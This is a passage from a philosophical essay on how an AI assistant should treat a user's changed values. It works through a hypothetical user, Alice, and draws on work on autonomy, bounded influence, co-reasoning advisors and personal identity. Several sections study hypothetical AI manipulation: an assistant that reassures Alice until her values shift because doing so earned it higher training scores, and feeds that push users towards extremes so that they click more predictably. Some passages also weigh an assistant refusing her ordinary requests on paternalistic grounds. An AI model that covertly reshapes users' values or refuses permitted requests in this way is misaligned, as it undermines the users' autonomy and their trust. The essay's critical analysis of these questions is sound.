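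Colburn himself explains adaptive preferences as the result of covert influence, which can explain what a person wants only if it stays hidden from them. The fox can't think "these grapes seem sour only because I can't reach them" and go on sincerely finding them sour. Similarly, a cinema might flash single frames of ice cream during a film to make the audience want some at the interval. People who learn about the trick may still want ice cream, but then they either have their own reasons or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

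In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) is concerned with machines that can meet their objectives better by changing people. A feed designed to get as many clicks as possible can show people what they already like, but it can get more clicks by making them more predictable. Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so such a feed may learn to push its users towards extremes. Whether feeds do this is an empirical question, which researchers have examined on X and other platforms.

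Russell proposed building machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which they start out uncertain about and learn from human behaviour. Such a machine could still change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and so realise them more fully. Russell lists this among the open problems for his approach in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. According to *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, he also asks whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to start preferring B.

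Ammann gives an example in which it matters how people acquire a taste. Daniel finds jazz so dull that he dozes off at a concert, but he suspects that his friend hears something in it that he is missing. He listens carefully for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only after she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference must be in how they acquired it. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, mainly because Daniel directed the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course.

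In her third case, which is closer to what an assistant does, a recommender system shows Finley a lot of videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley didn't set out to learn anything, and the company chose its algorithm largely for commercial reasons, but nobody drugged or threatened Finley. Ammann finds the case ambiguous. Most of an assistant's influence on its users' values is probably like this.

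### Four responses to one's own influence

The assistant could try to avoid influencing Alice's values. This needs the least justification, because it overrides nothing she wants now. The assistant only has to respect her preferences about how her own preferences form. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these preference-change preferences. Most people would object to subliminal advertising because it violates them. But no assistant can avoid all influence, since even one that suggests three restaurants has to put one of them first. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that even asking people what they prefer affects their answers. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent.

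If the assistant has already changed Alice, it could tell her so, perhaps by pointing out that she stopped asking about vegetables after it had reassured her for six weeks. The reason to tell her is that she has a claim to facts that bear on her decisions, and she remains free to ignore them. But disclosure does not make every kind of influence acceptable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that manipulation can work on people who are aware of it and know how it works. For example, a gambler may understand exactly how a slot machine keeps people playing and still play until midnight.

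Declining to act on the results is harder to assess, because it can do Alice no harm or a great deal. If developers decline to count her contentment as a success when they train or evaluate the assistant, she loses nothing, so the argument that influence can't justify itself is enough. But if the assistant refuses to order her burger, it overrides an adult's present wish because of its own mistake. Similarly, a man who talked a friend into smoking has good reason to stop offering her cigarettes, but that doesn't give him a right to hide the ones she buys.

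Trying to undo the change takes the most justification. The assistant's developers may have a duty to repair what they damaged, just as someone who breaks a window should pay for it. But this repair would be a second attempt to change Alice's values, which she is now content with. In the 1970s, some American parents hired "deprogrammers" to abduct their adult children from religious groups and argue them out of their new beliefs. Even when a group had recruited someone as unfairly as Elsa's cult recruited her, deprogramming was another unfair way to change that person's beliefs. An assistant that quietly steered Alice back towards salads would be doing the same on a smaller scale, so it should steer her back only if she asks.

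### What makes a change legitimate

Each of these responses requires a way to tell which influences are objectionable. The philosopher John Christman proposed looking at how a desire developed. Under his original conditions, quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development when they attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it. Their lack of resistance can't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection has to be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

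Suppose Alice rereads all her old conversations with the assistant. Each reassurance was kind, and she finds none that she would have resisted. Then she learns that the assistant reassured her so often because doing so had earned it higher scores in training, and she objects. Whether she objects therefore depends on how much of the process she sees. It also depends on whether she judges it as she was before the change or as she is now, since she now dislikes worrying and may be grateful to have stopped. Christman rules out reflection under distorting influences, but to apply that condition we would already need to know whether the reassurance distorted her reflection, which is roughly what we were using the test to find out.

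Christman later changed the test, as *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) explains. The person must now reflect on how a value arose and not feel alienated from it, meaning that they don't find it impossible to fit into an acceptable story of their life. Quante objects that "alienated" is ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, the test excludes little beyond severe inner breakdown, and the contented Alice passes easily. If milder alienation counts too, the test demands more than ordinary people can meet, since almost everyone has a few traits they would rather not have.

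Colburn's idea of covert influence gives a clearer answer about Alice. The test is whether the reassurance would still have worked if she had known why she was getting it. If it calmed her only because she took it for an honest opinion about her health, then the influence was covert and the change was not one she made for herself. If the assistant had calmed her with accurate facts about her blood tests, she could have known everything about the process and been just as calm. But Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for autonomy, and the slot machine would meet that condition too.

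A simpler approach is to ask whether the person endorses the change afterwards. A case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which Colburn discusses, shows a problem with this. A woman raised to want to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't feel that way. On reflection she endorses obedience, yet her reluctance seems more her own than the ideal of obedience does. The influence that produced a desire can also produce the person's endorsement of it. Kanwal and Tran's proposal includes a test of this kind, which judges the whole history by the person's preferences at the end of the period. The contented Alice would pass it, which is one reason they combine it with other limits.

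Ammann's condition that the person can still change course does not rely on the judgment of any one of Alice's selves. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) supports a similar condition on the ground that an AI delegate may carry out a person's stated aims while gradually narrowing their ability to revise them. Nobody is stopping Alice from going back to her diet, so she meets the condition if it requires only that. It has to require more, for example that she still comes across reasons to reconsider, and that the assistant would help her restart the diet as readily as it orders burgers.

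Even then, some good changes can't be reversed. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after seeing how a slaughterhouse works can't go back to not having seen it, and people reasonably choose to have children, which can't be undone either. Ammann accepts that a strict standard would exclude some welcome changes. Hers would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow worked by a process that was legitimate for everyone involved.

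I would therefore not rely on a person's later endorsement to show that a change the assistant caused was legitimate. The best evidence is that the influence would have worked even if the person had been fully aware of it, and that the person can still be talked out of their new values. An assistant can check both without deciding whether those values are good for the person.

### Limiting how far an assistant may move someone

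Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting the amount of influence, so that developers don't have to judge every change separately. They write θₜ for a person's preferences at time *t*, π for the assistant's policy (the rule by which it chooses what to do) and π₀ for a baseline policy. The divergence at time *t* is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ; π], E[θₜ; π₀]),

where E[θₜ; π] is what the person's preferences would be on average under that policy, and *d* is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

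Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every *t*.

The budget B limits the total influence over the whole period, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit its speed.

Suppose Alice would rate the importance of her health at 8 out of 10 every week under the baseline policy. Under the assistant's policy, her rating falls by half a point a week and reaches 6 after four weeks. The weekly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If her rating instead stayed at 8 for three weeks and fell to 6 in the fourth, the total would be only 2. The sudden change uses less of the budget, and with δ set at 2 both changes are allowed. As written, δ limits how far Alice's rating can be from the baseline in any week. Limiting how fast it moves away would require a cap on how much the gap can grow from one week to the next.

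The budget also has an odd effect on lasting changes. If the assistant led Alice to take up running, and this kept her half a point from the baseline, a budget of 20 would run out in 40 weeks. After that, the assistant would have to discourage her from running to stay within the limit. Averaging is another weakness. If a policy is equally likely to make Alice obsessed with her health, at 10, or careless about it, at 6, the average is 8 and the measured divergence is zero.

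These problems look fixable, but choosing the baseline is harder. The obvious baseline is Alice's life without the assistant, and Carroll and colleagues have built formal training objectives on a similar idea. But in that life she would still see advertisements. If they would have lowered her rating to 5, and the assistant helped her keep it at 8 as she had asked, her rating would be 3 points from the baseline and the assistant might break the limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction and discrimination, where people's preferences were already on a harmful course.

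They suggest that the right baseline depends on context, and that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. We could likewise compare Alice's assistant with a dietitian, who would try to change her eating habits, or with a waiter, who would not. The dietitian baseline would allow much more influence. Choosing between these baselines requires deciding what the assistant's job is, which no measurement can settle.

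No one can observe what Alice would have been like under another policy. A company can randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and compare how their values change on average, but it can't tell from the averages whether the assistant changed Alice herself. Bounded influence is therefore more useful for checking a whole product before release than for deciding which of one user's requests to fulfil.

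### Teachers, therapists and grateful users

Teachers and therapists also change what people value, and few of us want to discount the results. A pupil who has come to love chemistry needn't ask what she would have liked without the lessons. But her teacher doesn't rely on her later approval to justify the lessons. Everyone involved knows that a school sets out to change its pupils. People outside the classroom help choose the syllabus, and the pupil has other teachers and eventually leaves. A therapist's client has asked for help and can stop coming. Alice asked her assistant to help her eat well, not to help her care less about eating well. If she asked it to help her stop worrying, its mandate would be more like the therapist's, though a good therapist would still want to know what her doctor thought.

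*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) makes a narrower exception, arguing that the only general model we have of changing people's views while preserving their autonomy is the kind of philosophical inquiry Socrates practised. This model suits an assistant that can ask good questions, but the general claim seems too strong. Daniel learned to love jazz mostly by listening to it, without needing anyone to question him about his views.

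Alice may also be glad that she changed. Her gladness is a good reason not to reverse the change, but it is weaker evidence that the assistant was right to cause it. It would be stronger evidence if she were still glad after learning how the change came about. Suppose a man despises his neighbours' religion, and his assistant keeps suggesting street parties until he makes friends with them. He would have objected to this plan beforehand. When he later learns that the assistant chose the parties on purpose, he may be annoyed with it and still like his neighbours, because his new attitude rests on what he knows about them. The assistant overstepped, but nobody should try to restore his prejudice.

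### Paternalism, lock-in and the company's interests

An assistant that resists the changes it caused can easily become paternalistic. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) lists several conditions, any of which makes paternalism unjustified, including that the person is acting on well-informed and considered values, or that the helper could have given them the information they needed. Alice's assistant can tell her about its six weeks of reassurance, so it has no good case for refusing the burger instead. This objection seems to me decisive against refusing ordinary requests and secretly undoing changes, but it doesn't apply to disclosing the assistant's influence.

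Discounting can also cause lock-in, where a system keeps a person's values from changing. If Alice gets her assistant at 25, by 45 it will have had some part in most of what she has read, bought and decided. If it discounted every change it had influenced, it would still be acting on the values she had at 25. By Ammann's standard, preventing legitimate changes is as much a failure as causing illegitimate ones.

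Quante's answer to Christman suggests a way to limit this risk. He thinks we should treat people as autonomous by default and look into a particular value only when there is a reason to challenge it. The assistant would presume that Alice's values are her own unless it had specific evidence against this, such as a long run of reassurance just before she lost interest in her diet. If she heard the evidence and kept her new view, the assistant shouldn't raise the challenge again.

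The company that makes the assistant would decide what counts as evidence, and it has interests of its own. If a long conversation about her habits led Alice to cancel her subscription, the company could call that an induced change and discount it. It might be less suspicious if the same conversation led her to upgrade. English courts deal with a similar conflict of interest when someone makes a large gift to a trusted adviser. If ordinary motives don't explain the gift, the adviser has to show that the giver decided freely. Companies could accept the same burden of proof for changes that earn them money, such as a growing taste for restaurants that pay them commission.

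Users can't enforce such a rule because they see only their own conversations. Franklin and colleagues mention Cass Sunstein's proposal for "sludge audits", which they interpret as a search for mechanisms that change people's behaviour and preferences in ways those people would reject. To audit an assistant, outsiders would need the company's internal experiments as well as its chat logs. Alice's logs would show that the assistant recommended burgers, but not that another version had recommended soup and earned the company less.

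## The case for questioning a change with the user

Before an assistant can decide whether to follow Alice's new wish or how much weight to give it, it has to form a view of what happened to her old one. It could also ask her about the change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, develops this approach for personalised AI advisors, which are meant to help people live by their own values instead of values the developer chose.

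Lang calls the main difficulty the anchoring problem. An advisor "drops anchor" if it keeps to the values a user started with, and "chases the horizon" if it adjusts to whatever the user now values or hopes to become. An advisor that always drops anchor will miss real changes, and one that always chases the horizon will go along with every lapse and whim.

Lang's advisor keeps one model of the user as they are and another of their aspirational self, the person they would like to be. It builds both from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of online behaviour, and it gives the advice most likely to bring the user closer to the aspirational self. If a traveller whose aspirational self is a strict vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish her host has offered, the advisor will tend to advise against it. For Alice, the two models might record that she eats burgers on Fridays and that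 she wishes she didn't, a distinction that a single note such as "prefers healthy food" would lose.

Now suppose the traveller is a lapsed vegetarian. When the advisor mentions her ideal, she denies that it describes who she wants to be, rather than just asking for a night off. Lang sees three possible explanations. The advisor's models may have been wrong, in which case it should correct them. They may have been right until her values changed, in which case it should update them. Or they may still be right, and she denies it because she is giving in to temptation or doesn't know herself well. The advisor can raise the matter with her only if it still has a record of the old value, and memory systems that overwrite their notes may not keep one.

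### Callard on lapses and aspiration

Lang takes his account of lapses from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both without contradiction and weigh one against the other. A vegetarian who craves meat has what Callard calls an intrinsic conflict. From the point of view of her appetite, the pleasure of eating meat is a reason to eat it, but from the point of view she endorses, it is no reason at all. The two points of view exclude each other, so she can't settle the conflict by thinking harder about it. She lapses when she acts on a reason that counts only from the point of view she doesn't endorse, which is how she can sincerely say she knows better while she is eating.

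Aspiration is the effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully have. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) retells Callard's example of a music student, whom he names Jane. Jane wants to love music for its own sake but can't say what she expects to get out of it, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony. Callard calls her reason for listening proleptic. Part of it appeals to the person she is now, who wants a good grade, and the rest will be fully understood only by the music lover she is trying to become. Like someone who lapses or successfully resists temptation, Jane has an intrinsic conflict. But she tries to resolve it by learning what is good about music, while they only try to act in spite of it.

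Lang concludes that an advisor can rule out a lapse when the user's desires only compete for time or money. Otherwise, the advisor should work out with the user which point of view she endorses on reflection and support that one by default. It has to allow exceptions, because a new value may start out as the weaker point of view. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is wrong and feels guilty. An advisor that backed Huck's considered judgement would have told him to turn Jim in.

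Callard's own view fits the exceptions to Lang's default better than the default itself. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that nobody can acquire a new value just by endorsing it, because they would have to judge it by the values they already have. People who aspire to a new value instead judge by the standards of the person they are trying to become. If Alice's Friday dinners are the start of a serious love of food, her settled judgement as a dieter is the wrong test of them. But nobody can consult that later Alice yet, and most cravings for burgers don't lead to a new value, so Lang's default is reasonable in everyday cases.

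### Co-reasoning

Lang's remedy is co-reasoning, a continuing discussion in which the advisor and the user both have to give reasons. The advisor contributes its record of the user's behaviour over time, and she contributes her knowledge of her own mind and of a life that the advisor mostly can't see. If the advisor doubts that she has changed, it has to explain why, and the explanation should match how it actually reached its view. Lang admits that language models have had trouble giving explanations that do this. The user has to explain why the advisor should believe she has changed, but she doesn't have to show that her new values are good.

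Lang expects a value to persist unless something has happened to change it, so he lets the advisor ask for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. The advisor can decline to revise its models until the user justifies the revision, but it can't veto the user's choices.

That restriction matters more for an assistant that acts on the user's behalf. If Alice's assistant refused to order fast food until she explained herself, it would be holding her to her earlier commitment and also making her justify the change. It should therefore treat tonight's order separately from its memory, ordering the burger and marking its note about the commitment as disputed.

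Suppose Alice's commitment ended in June, and the assistant now has only a note that she wants to eat well. On a Friday in September, she asks for a burger and adds that she has never been one for diets. The assistant orders it and asks whether they can talk about this on Sunday.

On Sunday the assistant begins by asking Alice how she would like to eat these days. She says she wants to enjoy her food and stop thinking about it. The assistant then shows her what she wrote in March, with the date, and asks whether it misunderstood her or whether something has changed. Alice says she meant it at the time, but reading it now, she mostly notices how frightened she was. The assistant explains that it is still unsure because she also said she was finished with the diet one Friday in May, then asked for a week of soup recipes the following Monday. It asks what is different now. Alice replies that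 in May she was just hungry. Since then her blood pressure has been normal at two check-ups, and she has started walking to work, which she likes much better than counting vegetables. The assistant hadn't known about the check-ups or the walking. It replaces its note with two dated ones, one about what she wanted in the spring and one about what she wants now, and drops the subject.

A different answer from Alice would have supported a different conclusion. If she had written the March message to please her sister, the note would have been wrong from the start. If she had groaned and said she felt awful all Saturday, the assistant would have had good evidence of a lapse and could have offered to renew the commitment. If she had not known what to say, Lang would advise leaving the models alone until there is more evidence.

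Lang prefers questioning a change with the user to silent inference, partly because the advisor depends on her to learn what is happening in her life. He also thinks that people sometimes have to decide what to value, and an advisor that only predicted the user's decision would not have helped her make it. Callard makes a similar point about parents and teachers, who can help someone acquire a value but can't acquire it for her.

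### Telling the explanations apart

Lang's simplest test is the user's wording. If she says she has "never" held a value, the model was probably wrong, and if she says she "no longer" holds it, she has probably changed. He notes that this works only if she is truthful and knows herself well enough. People who have changed can sincerely say they were always like this, because people can underestimate how much they have changed, as the students Molouki and colleagues surveyed did. Alice, for example, said on Friday that she had never been one for diets, but by Sunday she remembered that she had.

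Feelings are another clue. Lang suggests that someone who feels she has betrayed her principles is probably lapsing, while someone who feels estranged from her old ideal has probably moved on. He accepts that other facts can outweigh this evidence, and they often will. People who leave a strict religion can feel guilty for years about things they no longer think wrong, and someone who lapses because she is hungry on a Friday evening may feel no guilt.

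A change in values is harder to judge when the user offers an argument for it. Lang discusses a utilitarian who concludes that utilitarianism is too demanding after his advisor tells him to give away his spare wealth. He may have discovered what he really believes, or he may have made up a theory to excuse himself from doing something he finds too hard. He could use the same words in both cases, and Lang concedes that telling the two cases apart through dialogue can seem almost hopeless.

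An assistant could try to assess a change in values from a long record of the user's choices, without discussing it with the user. For *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected such records by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, alcohol consumption and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

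On the repeated pairs, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Much of this is probably noise, because few people change their minds about the ethics of transplants within a couple of days, and the figure also includes contradictions within a single session of about 22 minutes.

Some of the differences between sessions look more systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then split the participants at the median, once by the stability of their answers and once by the stability of their models. The 196 people with more stable answers came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. Another 153 were unstable on both measures. They used many features throughout and kept changing the weight they gave each one. The remaining 55 had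 unstable answers but fairly stable models.

People who come to base their choices on one feature may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired of the task. An AI system should learn from their later choices in the first case, but probably not in the second. The choices look the same in both cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices don't reveal why an individual changed. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

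Unstable people were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the average error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 0.05 for a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, though that model made more errors in every group. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently each time. In three of four tests, errors for the people unstable on both measures also grew as the training data got older. An assistant's notes on such users may therefore go out of date soonest, and their changes are the hardest for it to interpret.

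The experiment lasted at most two weeks and used imaginary patients, while an assistant may have years of a user's real choices to learn from. The additional data would average out random inconsistency, but the assistant still could not use it to tell lasting tiredness from growing conviction.

The reasons people give can also be weak evidence. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked Swedish voters about issues that divided the left from the right before a general election. They secretly altered some of the answers to favour the opposite side, then asked the voters to explain them. The voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the alterations. If people can defend a political view they rejected minutes earlier, Alice can probably find a reason for wanting a burger. The two check-ups are therefore the most useful part of her explanation,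 because she could confirm them and they would be relevant even if she had explained herself badly.

### When the assistant caused the change

Lang's list lacks a fourth explanation, that the assistant changed the user's values. By Lang's tests, the contented Alice described by Carroll and colleagues has really changed, since she feels no guilt and says she "no longer" cares about eating well. The change is real, but the tests don't show what caused it.

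Lang's burden of proof makes this harder to catch because it is heaviest for abrupt and unexplained changes, and Alice changed over six weeks in small, pleasant steps. Lang does discuss an advisor's influence on its user, but as a separate design problem. He suggests that by default an advisor should influence people as little as it can, for example by sticking to factual statements in neutral language. That is a good default, but it doesn't help once Alice has changed. The assistant should also look at its own messages when deciding whether to question a change. On Sunday it might tell Alice that it said eleven times over the summer that she needn't worry about her diet, and ask whether she thinks that affected her.

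Alice may not know whether the assistant's soothing made her give up her diet, and even a trial could only narrow down the chance that it did. Suppose a company randomly gives some dieters a soothing version of the assistant and others a neutral one. After three months, 30% of the soothing group have given up their diets, compared with 20% of the neutral group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they are large enough, soothing must have raised the rate by about 10 percentage points. But this difference doesn't establish the exact chance that Alice, who had the soothing version and gave up, would have kept going without it.

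*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives the definition of this chance, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

Here X = 1 means that someone had the soothing version. Y = 1 means that they gave up the diet, and Y = 0 that they kept to it. Y(0) is the value Y would have had if they had been given the neutral version. Nobody observes Y(0) for someone who had the soothing version, so one can usually only put bounds on the answer, as Dawid and Murtas (2014) explain in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*.

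In this example, PN could be anywhere from one third to 1. It is one third if 20 of the 30 soothed users who gave up would have done so anyway and soothing caused only the other 10 to stop. But worry can also make people abandon a diet, so soothing may have kept 20 worriers on their diets and led 30 other people to stop who would otherwise have continued. In that case PN is 1. The trial would produce the same 30 and 20 either way. To fix PN at one third, the company would have to assume that soothing never helps anyone stay on a diet.

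Courts face the same problem when someone blames a product for an illness. In 2004, a federal court in California would not accept that silicone breast implants had caused a woman's cancer without evidence that they at least doubled the risk. If a trial shows that a risk has doubled, PN is at least one half. In this example, soothing raised the risk by only half, so Alice could not meet that standard.

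Even these bounds apply to Alice only if she resembles the people in the trial. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) discusses this condition as the "group-to-individual" issue. Evidence about the steps in between, such as whether she stopped worrying before she stopped dieting, can help, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that it may narrow the bounds only modestly, even under ideal conditions. A change over five years, during which Alice also moved house and made new friends, would be harder to attribute than one in a three-month trial.

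The assistant therefore shouldn't tell Alice that it changed her. It can show her what it said and report that, in a trial, people who heard similar things gave up their diets more often. She can then compare this with what else she remembers about that summer.

### Objections to being questioned

Questions also influence people. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, found that analysing their reasons for particular values led people to change them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, report that even chats with a neutral "thinking partner" briefly shifted people's priorities. If an assistant questioned Alice only when she strayed from her diet, it could push her back towards the diet without arguing for it.

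The danger is greater when the assistant's note is wrong. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people were led to false beliefs about their own earlier attitudes, made up reasons for those attitudes, and changed their views lastingly as a result. If the assistant wrongly told Alice that she used to care about organic food and asked what had appealed to her about it, she might think of a reason and begin to care. Lang foresees that an advisor's false claims about its users could become self-fulfilling. His main reply is that, since some influence is unavoidable, designers should choose the kinds that best preserve people's ability to decide for themselves. For Alice, the assistant would start with an open question and then show her what she originally wrote instead of a summary.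 It would also question changes that earn the company money as readily as ones that don't.

Questioning also puts a burden on people who have truly changed. Many religious conversions are "abrupt, large and unexplained." Pettigrew's Brenda, who converted in front of the *Pietà*, would probably have explained her conversion badly if questioned. Callard's aspirants can't fully explain themselves either, while an articulate person with a craving can. Katsafanas thinks aspirants can say more than Callard suggests. Jane, for example, can say that music seems valuable to her, although she doesn't know why, or that people she respects love it. Katsafanas once detested running but kept at it, partly to clear his head and be outside, and came to love it for its own sake. Early on, he could have given only those modest reasons. An assistant should accept reasons like these. Since Lang asks users to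 show only that they have changed, "I can't explain it, but I've felt like this since Easter" should usually be enough.

The objection that the assistant becomes a judge of its user's values is harder to answer. Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, criticises personalised advisors because of the unequal power between them and their users. In a passage that Lang quotes, Queloz imagines an advisor telling a user that she felt differently on "132 prior occasions" and that her present view is an outlier. She has no comparable record to answer with. Lang responds in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that overwhelming evidence *should* be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives said the same, or she found the pattern in her own diary, she would be right to take it seriously.

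This reply is more convincing about what Alice used to value than about what she values now. The 132 occasions are evidence that she rarely changes her mind, which is some reason for doubt. But anyone who changes a long-held view will have a long record of holding the old one. Unlike the assistant, her friends have also seen her outside the chats, and they can disagree with each other. The assistant chooses which old messages to cite, and it may have caused the change it is judging.

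A user cannot choose all the rules an AI advisor uses to judge changes in their values. Lang argues that the advisor needs a fixed theory of how values change. If a user could persuade it to replace that theory, it would approve the replacement using the old theory, and giving up the old theory would remove its basis for that approval. He suggests that companies might disclose the theory, for example by advertising a "Callardian" advisor. Queloz wants the public to be able to contest such rules, and Lang agrees, but he has reservations about how much democratic control this should involve.

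Alice has much less to fear from an assistant that misjudges her if nothing she wants depends on its verdict. If she asks for a burger, her answers should affect only what the assistant records and suggests next time, and she should be able to end the discussion by saying her mind is made up. If she asked it at two in the morning to move her savings to a betting account, it could reasonably question her first and wait until morning for her reply.

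## Does an earlier self have authority over a later one?

If Alice can end the discussion by saying that her mind is made up, then her present self has the authority to overrule the self who wrote the instruction in March. Anyone who wants the assistant to refuse her has to deny that she has this authority in at least some cases. Whether a person can bind herself for years depends partly on what makes her the same person over that time, a question Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons*.

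### Parfit on psychological connectedness

One traditional answer is that each person has a soul, or some other separate thing that stays the same through every change. Parfit found no good evidence for such a thing. He concluded that a person's continued existence consists only in facts about a body, a brain and a mind, a view he called reductionism. He compared a person to a nation, which exists but is nothing more than its citizens living on its territory and acting together in certain ways.

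The mental facts include what Parfit called direct psychological connections. Alice has such a connection to her earlier self when she remembers something that self experienced, carries out an intention it formed, or still holds one of its beliefs or desires. Two selves are psychologically connected when any of these connections hold between them, and this connectedness comes in degrees. It is strong if at least half as many connections hold over a day as hold over any day in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, which can link two selves who have very little in common.

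Suppose Alice loses a tenth of her remaining connections to her 25-year-old self every year. At 45 she has about 12 per cent left, although each day she was strongly connected to herself the day before. On the psychological account of identity that Parfit defended, this unbroken chain, or continuity, makes her the same person at both ages. But he thought connectedness was more important than continuity, and that neither owed its importance to identity. He argued for the second claim by imagining an operation in which each half of his brain goes into a new body. Two people wake up, and both remember his life and have his character. He can't be both of them, yet his relation to each contains everything he would care about if only one had survived.

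This view affects what people deserve and what they owe. Parfit imagines a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. He may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him to the young man. Parfit finds it plausible that commitments also weaken as these connections weaken. Pettigrew applies a similar idea to decisions, in which selves with more distant values can get less weight.

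### The Russian nobleman

A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking her is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

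Normally his request would release her from her promise. Most of us think that a person of sound mind can waive a promise made to him at any time, even a promise to ignore his later requests. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order not to. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. Parfit makes exceptions for conditions that cloud judgement, such as addiction or the extraordinary temptation that Ulysses faced at the mast.

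The middle-aged Russian's judgement is unimpaired, so his wife can think she is still bound only if she thinks he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit finds this understandable. In her view, the young man she married and still loves is gone, and nobody else can release her, just as nobody can release someone who promised a friend, now dead, to look after his children. Parfit does not say she has to see it this way, because there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins.

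Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same separation between selves should limit the young man's power. Parfit sees some force in the claim that people can bind only their present selves. If that claim is right, the young socialist had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if the young husband is as good as dead, she is his widow, whereas the document requires the consent of his wife.

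Parfit could answer that the selves are only partly separate. But then, as Beck points out, the older man keeps part of his right to release her. The wife is right only if her husband has changed so much that he can no longer speak for the young man, yet so little that the young man could still decide what happens to the older man's property. It is hard to see how one degree of change could meet both conditions.

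### Korsgaard on acting as one person

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She thinks people must still treat themselves as one person because they have to act.

Her argument starts with what makes you one agent at a single moment. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own signals to your limbs, you would get nothing done until they agreed. You are one agent now because you have only one body to act with. You also choose between your desires rather than just waiting to see which is strongest, and for that you need some way of choosing that you regard as your own.

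Over longer periods, the argument relies on the fact that most things people care about take time. Careers and friendships last for years, and even someone who exercises for her health assumes she will be around to benefit. If a series of different agents occupied your body, each would need the others' cooperation to have any kind of life. Korsgaard also doubts that a merely present self with its own purposes exists, since whatever you identify with now will usually extend into your future.

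Parfit might reply that this makes the unity of a life a matter of convenience. Korsgaard accepts that the unity is practical but thinks the need for it is overwhelming. She compares a person to a state, which exists only when its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together. Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies to Parfit like this one fail. But even if Korsgaard's reply succeeds, it does not give the Alice of March final authority. A state stays the same state when its parliament repeals an old law. If a person is like a state in this way, Alice's old decisions stand until she changes them, and she can change them without becoming someone else.

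Korsgaard distinguishes between changes by their origin. Philosophers writing about identity often imagine mad surgeons who alter people's characters, and she suggests these stories are disturbing partly because the change comes from outside. Someone who wants to be braver and takes a drug to overcome her cowardice can remain herself, however different she becomes. By this standard, Alice is the author of the change if she gave up her diet after months of thought. It is less clear that she is the author if her assistant soothed her into giving it up. Korsgaard admits that the line can be hard to draw, for example when someone changes drastically after a tragedy.

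### Margo and her directive

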